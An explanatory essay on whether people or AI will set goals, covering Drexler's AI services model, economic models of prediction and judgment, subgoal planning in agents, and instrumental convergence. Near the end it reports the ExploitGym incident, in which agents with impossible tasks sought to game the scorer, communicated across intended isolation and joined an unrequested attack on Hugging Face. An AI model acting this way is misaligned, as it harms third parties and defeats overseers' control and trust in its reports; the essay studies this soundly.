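# Whether deciding what to pursue stays with people or is automated

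## The AI services model and where its goals come from

Goal-setting means proposing goals, judging them, committing to some, and later revising or dropping them. In most work, people have done all of this themselves and used machines to carry out the work. AI systems now carry out more of it and do some of the planning too. Many writers on AI expect people to keep setting the goals while machines work out how to achieve them.

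*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed this expectation into a theory. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer already known for his writing on nanotechnology, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his services model, advanced AI is a growing collection of services that people call on, rather than one general artificial mind with purposes of its own.

### The terms, with a birthday party

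Suppose Anna wants her grandmother to enjoy her eightieth birthday. She wants this for its own sake, so it is an *ultimate end* (philosophers also say terminal or final end). Hiring a room and getting the cousins to come are *subgoals*, or instrumental goals, because Anna cares about them only as ways to help her grandmother enjoy the day.

An *AI service* is a system that performs a bounded task on request and delivers a result, without lasting aims of its own. For example, Anna is planning a family party and uses a translation program to put the invitation into Portuguese for the cousins who read nothing else. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some outcome. Anna would be using one if she handed the whole party to a program that spent six weeks writing to restaurants, chasing replies and moving the booking when the guest list grew. In both cases Anna is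 the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf the system acts. The party program will come up with subgoals she never mentioned, such as paying the deposit before Friday, but Anna still sets the ultimate goal.

The line between service and agent is blurry. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the later report, Drexler (2018) conceded that nobody has a sharp definition of an agent. He was inclined to use the word for any system that plans, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed toward goals. A self-driving car fits that description and also provides a service. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), a blog post on Drexler's ideas, treats software as more of an agent the more domains its goals cover and the further ahead they reach. Anna's party program deals with one event and has nothing left to do the day after, so it is an agent to a fairly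 small degree.

### What Drexler proposed

Drexler, writing mostly between 2016 and 2018, argued against a view best known from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In that view, advanced AI arrives as a single agent that improves itself and acts to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world. The outcome then depends on whether the scores match what people care about.

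Drexler starts from how developers produce AI systems, which is through research and development, a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks. If AI becomes good enough to automate human tasks in general, it will automate these too, piece by piece. AI technology will then speed up its own improvement without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler calls the end state "comprehensive AI services", a range of services that keeps widening because one of them is developing new services. This world still includes agents, such as self-driving cars, because people want them. But they are products that developers build for a purpose, and progress in AI doesn't depend on them.

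Drexler's favourite example of high intelligence without agency is translation. Translating superbly might require knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, but a translation program only turns one string of text into another. Drexler expects developers who optimise such a program for quality and efficiency to focus its computation on translating, because any other computation would be wasted.

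Drexler defines services as tasks performed to serve a client. The client may be another program, as when a system that designs aircraft calls on one that simulates airflow, but in his model the requests ultimately trace back to people who wanted something. Whoever develops a new service has to understand its purpose, and Drexler lists human requests, inferred preferences and feedback from use as the guides.

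Drexler expects developers to train models on sources such as news, fiction, law and advice columns to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. These "inferred preferences" would fill in whatever a request leaves unsaid. Anna never asked for a restaurant without stairs, but a decent model of human concerns would add that requirement for an eighty-year-old guest. So even on Drexler's account, goals can come from people without anyone having chosen them for that task.

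Drexler distinguishes between human participation, guidance and monitoring in AI research. People who participate do some of the work inside the research loop and may slow it down. People who guide set objectives and assess results, while people who monitor watch for danger and intervene. He argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop, and that a race for speed therefore gives developers no reason to drop them.

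Outside ends matter for safety too. Bostrom had argued that agents with a wide range of goals would converge on certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler ties these subgoals to final goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. A translation job has no such scope. (He adds, less comfortingly, that the human organisations using AI services might well chase the same subgoals.)

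Drexler presents the model as a description of how developers already work, and advises them to continue that way. Critics suspect they will ignore this advice. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* has some sympathy for the belief that developers will want quite agent-like systems at around the time services reach human level. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on his own essays, Drexler still calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity", and says people can steer it through structured workflows.

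### Biomedical research without a definition of welfare

Medicine is a harder case than translation, because nobody thinks a translation program needs a theory of the good life. Drexler takes up an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people for experiments. Ruling these out would apparently require writing human welfare into the system's goal, and nobody knows how to do that.

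Drexler answers that nobody has a good reason to build the system in the example. Biomedical research involves many jobs. Some people develop techniques, run experiments or model biological systems, while others allocate money, manage projects or review a competitor's work. Physicians treat patients, and regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the whole field. Even one new diagnostic test draws on several kinds of expertise, and Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as a single task for a generic system to learn. They would automate the separate tasks and then the coordination between them.

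Drexler says that investing resources, experimenting on living subjects, and clinical use call for strong human oversight, which laws and institutional rules typically already require. He calls this oversight "part of the task". AI tools could improve it, for instance by describing a research proposal in terms of its expected consequences for people, or by flagging the few proposals most likely to worry someone.

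The pieces don't need formal specifications either. Developers train good translation systems with examples and performance measures, even though no one has written down exactly what it is to translate a sentence. Drexler thinks the same may hold for a wide range of concrete biomedical tasks. A system can predict how a protein folds without estimating how much a year of healthy life is worth.

This argument works against the kidnapping scenario, but less well when someone has to decide what to research. Drexler writes that allocating resources means assessing competing proposals by their costs and benefits to human beings, and he includes managerial tasks among those that AI could automate. A system that ranks a malaria vaccine above a better hip implant has compared their effects on human welfare, even if it contains no definition of welfare. The model then relies on human overseers and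 on predictions of what people would approve. Drexler concedes that criteria for approval may be straightforward for self-driving cars yet "intractable" for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. So his argument shows that one can automate much of medicine without settling what is good for people, but not that one can automate the choice of research programmes in the same way.

### Who keeps the strategic decisions

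Drexler expects people to keep high-level decisions because of the incentives involved. In the heading of the relevant chapter, he writes that competitive pressures "provide little incentive" to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems, and he ends the chapter expecting senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged". He doesn't argue in that chapter that people would make better choices or that they have a right to make them. Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, says only that humans "might" retain such control, though he wrote the summary in 2017 from an earlier version of the text.

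The argument for the forecast rests on a contrast between tactics and strategy. Competition pushes tactical control toward machines, because whoever waits for a human when guiding a missile or trading shares by the millisecond loses. Strategy unfolds slowly, and the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Drexler argues that people can still handle emergencies because a strategy chosen slowly can include fast responses, as when American planners spent decades on a nuclear strategy that provides for an immediate counterstrike. If time is really short, a decision maker can scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice".

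Drexler says that giving up control brings growing risks for shrinking benefits "absent high confidence" that AI systems will choose in line with human preferences. If people came to have that confidence, justified or not, this part of the argument would be much weaker.

The quality of the menu of options also depends on who writes it. Drexler deals with one version of this problem, the manipulative adviser, by changing what developers reward. Suppose a client follows a piece of advice with probability *p*, and the result is worth *V* on average if the client follows it and *U* if not. If developers score an AI adviser on actual results, its average score is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*U*. When *V* is larger than *U*, the adviser can raise that score by raising *p*, whether through better advice, persuasion or deceit. If developers score it on *V* alone, changing *p* doesn't affect its score. That seems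 right, but it addresses only the adviser's incentive to push clients into following its advice. An honest adviser still decides which options the client sees, and Drexler warns that competition for customers may favour appealing advice over good advice.

### The steps of setting a goal

Someone who picks from a menu has set a goal in one sense, and in another sense has done rather little. It helps to take the activity apart:

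1. *Noticing a possibility.* Anna realises that her grandmother turns eighty in June and that the cousins could all be in the country.
2. *Proposing a goal.* She turns this into something one could aim at: a party, on that weekend.
3. *Estimating its worth.* Would her grandmother actually enjoy it, or would she rather have a quiet lunch?
4. *Committing resources.* Anna pays the deposit. Up to here it was an idea, and changing her mind cost nothing.
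5. *Revising or stopping.* Her grandmother falls ill in May, and somebody has to decide whether the plan still makes sense.

The services model gives some of the five at least partly to AI. Drexler's list of possible AI services includes consulting services that propose new products and services, which covers proposing and probably much of noticing. AI systems would also help to estimate worth by projecting costs, benefits and risks and by criticising one another's proposals. He most clearly reserves commitment for people, who would choose among strategies and keep strong oversight of where the money goes. He says that strategies are normally revised as circumstances and preferences change. A machine can track circumstances, but it is up to the people who hold the preferences, at least at first, to say whether those have changed.

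So the claim that people set the goals can be true of the fourth step even if AI systems do most of the work in the first three. A head of research who approves nine out of ten AI-written proposals has the authority to set goals, but having that authority doesn't determine how much of the goal-setting she does.

### Three things the claim can mean

"Goal-setting is a lasting human role" combines three separate claims, about skill, rights and what the work is for.

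The claim about skill is that people are better at deciding what to pursue. Experiments and track records can provide evidence on this. For example, researchers could have people and machines choose among the same research projects, then see later whose choices turned out well. Any such comparison needs an agreed measure of success, which is easier to find for some goals than for others. The result can also change with the next generation of systems, so a lasting role for people would require some reason for their advantage to persist.

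People might also have the right to set goals, whether or not they are good at it. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon correctly believes would help her. The surgeon doesn't gain the right to make that decision by having better medical judgment, and it is hard to see why a machine with even better judgment would. The relevant evidence is moral and legal argument about consent, accountability and who bears the consequences.

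Another claim is that human ends give the work its point. Curing cancer is worth doing because people suffer from cancer and want to live. This claim is about where value comes from, so it needs a philosophical defence, which depends partly on whether ultimate ends can be better or worse at all. It could also be true even if people chose almost nothing, just as a trustee may pick every investment in a fund that is for a child.

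Drexler's definition of a service comes close to this last claim, because the purpose of a task performed for a client comes from the client. But a definition can't guarantee that all future AI systems will have clients. Drexler acknowledges that an autonomous system might act without serving anyone else's purposes, and he thinks it would then be more appropriate to speak of the system's goals than of services.

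## Why judgment is said to be the lasting human contribution

Drexler expects people to keep the big decisions because competition gives them little reason to hand those decisions over. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, are more hopeful about human skill because they think better machines make human judgment more valuable.

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) describes AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. When something gets cheaper, people use more of it, and they want more of what goes with it and less of what it replaces. As cheap digital arithmetic changed photography, demand for camera hardware and software rose and demand for film chemicals fell. The economists expected cheap prediction to lower the value of human forecasting and raise the value of human judgment.

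"Judgment", in the narrow sense used in this argument, means working out how much each possible outcome is worth, as distinct from predicting which one will occur. Suppose a bank's software puts the chance that a card payment is fraudulent at 5%. Someone still has to decide how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with letting a fraudulent payment through. Among the steps that make up goal-setting, judgment in this sense corresponds to estimating worth.

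### The model, with a garden

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, built a small model of this. A decision maker chooses between a safe action, which pays *S* whatever happens, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. There are two states, with probabilities *μ* and 1 − *μ*. In each state the risky action pays either *R* or *r*, where *R* > *S* > *r*, and she doesn't know which until she has thought about it. Beforehand, she puts the chance of *R* in any given state at *v*. The economists add two assumptions:

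*vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* ≤ *S*

max{*μR* + (1 − *μ*)*r*, *μr* + (1 − *μ*)*R*} ≤ *S*

The first makes the safe action the default for someone who hasn't thought about the payoffs. Under the second, someone who finds that the risky action is good in one state and bad in the other still chooses the safe action unless she knows which state is coming.

Say Anna can hold her grandmother's birthday in a restaurant, which is worth 60 in any weather, or in a garden, which is worth 100 if it suits her grandmother and 0 if it doesn't. The day is equally likely to be hot or cool. Anna hasn't yet considered whether her grandmother would be exhausted by heat or mind sitting outside in a coat, so she puts the chance that the garden suits her at one half in either weather. The garden is then worth 50 on average, so Anna books the restaurant.

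If Anna now has a perfect weather forecast but no time to think, she learns that the day will be hot. She doesn't know how her grandmother copes with heat, and books the restaurant anyway. She still gets 60, so the forecast was worth nothing.

If she thinks it through but has no forecast, she takes the garden only if she finds it suitable in both kinds of weather, which has a one in four chance. Otherwise she stays with the restaurant. Ignoring for now the effort of thinking, her expected payoff is *v*²*R* + (1 − *v*²)*S* = 25 + 45 = 70.

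With both the forecast and the thinking, she only needs to know whether the garden is suitable in the coming weather. The garden is suitable half the time, so on average she gets *vR* + (1 − *v*)*S* = 50 + 30 = 80.

Judgment therefore adds 10 without a forecast and 20 with one. If a forecast arrives with probability *e*, judgment is worth 10 + 10*e*, so a better forecasting service makes Anna's knowledge of her grandmother more valuable.

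In the full model, thinking takes time. In each period the decision maker finds the answer with probability *λ*, and a payoff that comes one period later is worth a fraction *δ* as much. The average share of the payoff left once she has an answer is *q* = *λ*/(1 − (1 − *λ*)*δ*). If Anna has an even chance of settling the question each week, and a week's delay reduces the party's value by a tenth, *q* is about 0.91. She can always skip the thinking and book the restaurant at once for 60. The table shows the best she can do.

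| Ease of judgment (*q*) | Without a forecast | With a forecast | What the forecast adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 60.75 | 72 | 11.25 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 10 |

When thinking is very slow, Anna doesn't bother, so the forecast is useless. As thinking gets easier, the forecast becomes more valuable, but only up to a point. In the last row it adds slightly less, because she can easily consider both kinds of weather and has less need to know which one to think about. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general result that prediction and judgment are complements until judgment gets easy enough, and substitutes after that. Deciding what is worth pursuing is seldom quick, so this limit probably doesn't weaken their argument much.

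### Who supplies the judgment

In the model, better prediction can increase the demand for judgment. But Agrawal and colleagues state in a footnote that "we assume that only humans can do judgment". They reasoned that, beyond some rudimentary experiments, AI had no way to work out what people value. That was reasonable when they first presented the chapter in 2017, but it is much less so now that a language model can give a sensible answer about whether a frail eighty-year-old should spend a July afternoon outdoors.

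Agrawal and Goldfarb explained self-driving cars as systems that predict what a human driver would do. One reader of the 2016 article asked why a machine couldn't also predict the human consensus on an ethical question and adopt it. Another replied that judgment complements predictions about the state of the world, but that predictions about people's actions substitute for it. This reading of the model seems right to me. The argument is weakest here, because a forecast of what Anna would decide could make her judgment unnecessary, even though a weather forecast makes it more valuable.

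### Spotting opportunities and valuing outcomes

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later divided judgment in two in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025). *Payoff judgment* is knowing which action fits a situation, as when a physician who has a diagnosis knows how to treat it. *Opportunity judgment* is noticing that there is something to start or improve. The 2019 model left out this first step of goal-setting by giving the decision maker her two options.

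The simplest version concerns a worker who improves a product round by round. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability *γ*. If she spots one, she carries it out and gains *M*; if she doesn't, the work ends. Her expected total is

*V* = *γM*/(1 − *γ*)

A worker with *γ* = 0.5 can expect to gain *M*, and one with *γ* = 0.9 can expect 9*M*. If design software raises *M* from 10 to 15, the first worker's expected gain rises by 5 and the second's by 45. Opportunity judgment always complements the tool in this model, because a worker who finds more to do uses the tool more often.

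Payoff judgment complements a tool only if the tool makes the work more likely to succeed. It may not, because people put in less effort when a tool helps them, and they may cut back so much that the work succeeds less often.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), seems to support the opposite view. It found that better prediction lowers the value of spotting hidden opportunities and raises the value of spotting hidden costs. Without a forecast, Anna books the restaurant, and only good news about the garden could change her mind. If perfect weather is forecast, she plans on the garden, and only bad news, such as a wasps' nest by the table, could change her mind.

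The two results are compatible because "opportunity" means something different in each. In the 2018 result, it means a hidden advantage of an option already under consideration, while in the 2025 result it means something new to do. Together, the results suggest that people with good prediction machines would be most useful for finding new projects and spotting flaws in attractive ones.

### Who gains from scarce judgment

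The 2025 model also includes skill at carrying out the work, and the tool helps the least skilled workers most. Under the particular wage formulas that Agrawal and colleagues use, a tool of quality *θ* adds *θ*/*s* to what a worker of skill *s* gains from each opportunity, so someone with half the skill gets twice the boost. But workers get that boost on every opportunity they find, so differences in opportunity judgment matter more as tools improve. Inequality first falls and then rises if workers differ enough in skill to begin with, but it rises from the start if they differ only in judgment.

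Decent evidence supports the first phase. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) cites a study of call-centre workers by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which AI raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novice and low-skilled workers, but made little difference to the most experienced.

Evidence for the second phase is thinner. In a university debating competition, a researcher gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants. It helped weaker debaters to be clearer, and stronger ones to be more credible and better at refuting opponents. Agrawal and colleagues treat clarity as execution, and credibility and refutation as judgment, but the study didn't measure execution and judgment separately. They also cite Microsoft's Kinect sensor. After it reached research laboratories, specialists in machine vision published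 less, and generalists who could see new uses for the sensor did better.

Evidence from earlier technology doesn't show which phase will last. In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) report evidence that computers increased inequality between people with different levels of education but reduced it between people with different levels of cognitive ability.

If Agrawal and colleagues are right, the lasting human contribution will come disproportionately from people who already have good judgment, and it may move to different jobs. Their 2019 chapter discusses radiologists, who read scans and report what they probably show. Once software does that, someone must still decide whether to do a biopsy or leave the patient alone, and the chapter leaves open whether a radiologist is the best person to make that decision.

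Agrawal and colleagues also expect judgment to hold back full automation. In their 2025 model, an automated system relies on judgment that someone specified before the task began, which they assume is never better than a person's. Small shortfalls in judgment then produce large differences in expected results. A machine working alone that spots opportunities with probability 0.8 can expect 4*M*, while a person with probability 0.9 can expect 9*M*. They conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive by making flexible human judgment more productive.

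If the assumption is false, the same arithmetic favors machines. A machine with *γ* = 0.95 could expect 19*M*, more than twice the person's total. So the model shows why a small advantage in judgment matters so much, but it doesn't show that people will keep the advantage.

### When judgment turns into prediction

In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues defined judgment as an intervention that nobody can describe in advance, but they conceded that this definition works only for a moment in time. Each time a person overrides a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine's developers gain a piece of data. With enough of this data, the machine can infer when such costs arise, and prediction replaces the person's judgment.

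A book excerpt carried by O'Reilly gives the example of braking. New drivers learn to brake in a way that is comfortable for their passengers, and Waymo's cars had to learn this too. Writing a rule for each of the thousands of such decisions would be impractical, so developers train the cars instead. How much a passenger's comfort matters is a question of value, yet a machine can learn a workable answer from examples.

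Agrawal and colleagues name three obstacles to automating judgment. The data may be unavailable for privacy reasons. Workers may refuse to train their replacement, or sabotage the training. Some events, such as presidential elections, happen too rarely to provide enough examples.

Rarity matters most for goal-setting, because people and institutions make many of their largest choices only once, such as whether to build a new capital or leave a scientific field. Still, a choice that is rare for the person making it can be common in the records. Anna may organise only one eightieth birthday, but a model can learn from thousands of accounts of other people's.

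Unprecedented choices are harder for machines to learn, but they are hard for people too. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, assumes that a decision maker can learn a payoff only by experiencing the situation that produces it. If so, nobody has practised judgment about a situation that has never occurred. People can reason by analogy, which the 2018 paper counts as part of judgment, but that gives them an advantage only if they do it better than machines.

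In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that machines could handle both the most common situations, where people already know the best action and can program it, and the rarest, where nobody can work out anything better than a default. People would keep the cases in between, which are too unusual to program but predictable enough to be worth thinking about. Even there, developers could use people's decisions to automate more cases.

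### The record of automated skills

Another argument against a lasting human role is based on what happened to other skills. City driving once seemed too hard to automate because programmers would have had to write an almost endless list of rules. Developers then trained systems on human driving instead. Anyone who believes that choosing goals is different should be able to explain why it won't be automated the same way.

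Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers this question about its own research. Its June 2026 *When AI builds itself* described research taste and judgment as an area of human advantage "for now". This covers choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. On a cautious reading, AI development still speeds up even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because people spend their time setting directions while Claude does nearly everything else.

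The bolder reading is that research taste "might be just another AI capability" that systems lack for a while and then acquire. Anthropic compares it with explaining why a joke is funny, theory of mind (working out what someone else believes or wants) and solving linguistic riddles. It also points to early signs of improvement, including a test in which Claude models suggested next steps for research sessions that had gone off course. Anthropic sells these models, and most of the evidence comes from inside the company, though it concedes that today's training methods may not be enough.

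The comparison has some force, because all three skills once looked like signs of a distinctly human understanding and none could be reduced to a simple set of rules. But a list of skills that machines have acquired leaves out the ones they haven't, so it can't show on its own that machines will acquire every skill.

The skills on the list could also be judged by standards that didn't depend on the machine. A riddle has an answer, a theory-of-mind test has a correct response about what a character believes, and people can usually recognise a good explanation of a joke. Developers can use such standards to see whether a system is improving, and often to train it to improve.

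People also set the goal and the measure beforehand in Anthropic's most striking result. The company's researchers ask each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic writes that "every capability we can measure" has followed the same upward curve, but this claim doesn't cover capabilities it can't measure.

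Some parts of goal-setting can be checked against an outside standard. If Anna picks a restaurant to please her grandmother, she can judge her choice by whether her grandmother enjoys the day. Research taste can also be checked against results, but more slowly and less reliably, because a project's value may take years to emerge and nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced. This makes research taste harder to learn for both people and machines, but it is no reason to think that only people can learn it.

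When results take a long time to arrive, developers can train a system on human choices or approval instead. This may be enough to automate a good deal of judgment. But scoring well on agreement with people is poor evidence that the system has become better than they are, because a system that disagrees with them for good reasons scores no higher than one that is wrong.

It is less clear what would count as success in choosing ultimate ends, and philosophers disagree about whether such choices can be better or worse. If they can't, neither people nor machines could be better at making them, and the record of automated skills is no evidence that machines will overtake people here. Any case for leaving ultimate ends to people would then have to rest on their right to choose, or on the ends being theirs.

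## How intermediate goals are worked out from a given end

Most of the goals people pursue on a given day are subgoals. To give her grandmother a good birthday, for example, Anna needs a guest list, a date and a room. A capable program given the same end could work out much the same subgoals. The idea that people set the ends and machines find the means therefore has some merit, but it only works if one can tell ends from means. This is hard when the end is vague, or when the means affect something else people care about.

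### What a subgoal is worth

Anna can start by asking what would have to be true for her grandmother to enjoy the day. Her grandmother should be comfortable, for example, and have people she loves around her. Some of these subgoals depend on others, such as telling the cousins the date in time for them to book flights. Anna then estimates how much each subgoal would help and what it would take, pursues the best ones, checks whether they have worked, and revises the list if they haven't.

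The estimate can be written as a formula. Let *U* be what the end is worth, *p* the chance of reaching subgoal *g* if one tries, and *c* the cost of trying. Let *a* be the chance of achieving the end with the subgoal in place, and *b* the chance without it. The value of pursuing the subgoal is then

*W*(*g*) = *p*(*a* − *b*)*U* − *c*

Suppose the grandmother's enjoyment is worth 100 to Anna, and is 90% likely if the cousins come and 60% likely if they don't. Anna has a 50% chance of persuading them, and the phone calls and help with fares cost 5. Inviting them is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 10, so she should try. A band is 95% likely to turn up, but it would raise the chance of enjoyment only from 60% to 70%, and it costs 12. Hiring one is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 − 12 = −2.5, so she should not.

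If *a* equals *b*, the subgoal only costs money. Once the grandmother falls ill and the party is called off, the room serves no purpose, and a sensible planner cancels it.

The formula values each subgoal separately, but a room is worth little without guests, so a planner has to value subgoals as parts of a whole plan. And *c* contains only the costs that somebody thought to count. If the band would keep the neighbours' baby awake, the value above should be lower than −2.5.

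### Options in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning researchers gave subgoals a mathematical form long before language models could plan. The most widely used version is the options framework, from 1999. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) define an option by the states in which it may start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the chance of stopping in each state. For a robot in an office building, "reach the stairs" could be an option. A higher-level policy picks options, so it doesn't have to plan the force on every joint.

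When the robot carries an option through to the end, the option's value is

*q*(*s*, *o*) = *r*(*s*, *o*) + E[*γ*^*τ* *v*(*s*′)]

Here *r*(*s*, *o*) is the reward the system expects to collect along the way, with costs counted as negative rewards. The option stops after *τ* steps in a state *s*′, whose value is *v*(*s*′), and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. As in Anna's formula, the value of a subgoal depends on the cost of reaching it and how good one's position is afterwards.

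Suppose Anna's party program can chase the cousins for three weeks, with a penalty of 2 a week, and end up in a position worth 80. Or it can settle for the neighbours after one week, with a penalty of 2, in a position worth 65. With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.95 per week, chasing the cousins scores higher, at 62.9 to 59.8. With *γ* = 0.9, settling for the neighbours scores higher, at 56.5 to 52.9. The discount factor here expresses how much Anna minds waiting, so whoever sets it decides a small part of what she wants.

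Designers often give each option its own reward. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, a 2026 paper, describes an arrangement where a manager picks subgoals and receives the reward for the whole task, while a worker receives a separate reward for progress on the current subgoal. This makes learning easier, but a worker rewarded for reaching a set of stairs, for example, learns to reach them whether or not they lead anywhere useful.

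A system without this arrangement can also keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves its end. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired a goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests and kept collecting keys, even though more keys no longer raised its chance of success (*a* equalled *b*). Thorstad thinks systems with much broader training are less likely to make this mistake, and points out that any current language model can explain what is wrong with hoarding keys.

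The choice of subgoals can also rule out good solutions. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the movements from scratch, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

### How present agents plan

Agents built on language models go through similar steps in words. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, traces the common split between a planner and an executor back to this earlier work. It also describes SayCan, a robotics system that weighted each step a language model proposed by whether the robot could carry it out, which is roughly the *p* in Anna's formula.

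In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a planning loop for agents that use websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, read the task and the current page and wrote a list of subgoals. One task was to find the Pennsylvania filming location of the programme *The Chair*. The agent first had to identify the college from the right Wikipedia page, then find it on a map. At each step, the agent reviewed its record, checked which subgoals it had reached and worked out what should come next. If a subgoal was still open, it made a new plan for reaching it.

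The loop raised Gemini's success rate by about ten percentage points on a set of web tasks. Without it, the models tested most often failed by getting stuck midway and repeating the same actions, which accounted for roughly 42% to 49% of their failures.

The share of subgoals an agent had completed was a good indicator of whether it would succeed. Given one successful run and one failed run, the successful one had the higher share about 84% of the time. But about a fifth of the runs that completed every subgoal still failed, and about 40% of the successful runs had skipped at least one. A list of subgoals is a guess about how to complete the task, so an agent still has to check its work against the original task.

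Some systems revise their plans less. The planner in *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) writes its list once, before the agent interacts with its environment, and does not revise it. Chen and colleagues say that planning everything first works well if the world is predictable enough for the plan to stay valid. Replanning at every step copes better with surprises, but it takes more computation and the agent can lose track of the overall task. One study in their survey found that, for well-defined data tasks, making a full plan and revising it only when needed was as accurate as reasoning afresh at every step and used a third to a half as much text.

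All of these agents start from an instruction, unlike systems that generate goals without a given end.

### Why different ends favour the same subgoals

Some subgoals help with almost any end. A program that schedules operations, one that looks for billing errors and one that recruits patients for a trial have quite different ends, but all three could adopt the subgoal of getting access to a hospital's records.

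*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose designers only wanted it to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals to acquire more of both.

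In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into a thesis he called instrumental convergence. Certain subgoals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Thorstad objects to the inference marked by "so". Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In Anna's formula, the robbery would bring him closer to his goals, but *c* is far too high. If an agent's *c* included only its own effort, the same robbery might seem worthwhile. Omohundro's claim allows for exceptions, since he says the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

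Philosophers also disagree about how many subgoals are convergent. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, and is sceptical of most of Bostrom's list. The obvious reply is that resources are useful because they put an agent in a better position later, so a proper test of the thesis has to model actions that improve an agent's later position. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent subgoal but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

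Drexler argues that a bounded task doesn't call for unlimited resources, which seems right for translation. But limiting the task doesn't by itself limit the means, and an agent can do a lot of damage while trying to finish a small task.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through a specified weakness and retrieve some data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

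Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, later investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

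Nobody had asked for the attack, and agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that it "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion is tentative, because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

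If that reading is correct, the agents were mostly doing ordinary means-ends reasoning. To pass, they had to satisfy the scorer, knowing how it worked would help, and Hugging Face might have clues. But they had also changed the end from breaking into the test software, as OpenAI had asked, to getting the score. An agent with an impossible task had no subgoal that could advance the assigned end, so it should have reported this and stopped.

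The incident is also a small case of convergence, in which agents with many different tasks took up the same subgoal because one scorer graded them all. Some risked failing their own task by joining experiments to get information for the group. This is decent evidence that current agents can converge on a subgoal nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence of a general drive toward power, because these agents shared a test and a scorer and came from the same company.

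The incident makes Thorstad's point about keys and chests less reassuring. A language model may be able to explain why a subgoal is a mistake, but these agents could tell that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. But Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and the incident doesn't come close to establishing that.

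### When the end is vague

The agents had a clear assignment, but people often start with a much vaguer goal. Anna can't work out from "a nice birthday" whether to look for a room with a dance floor or a quiet table for six, and more information about rooms won't settle it.

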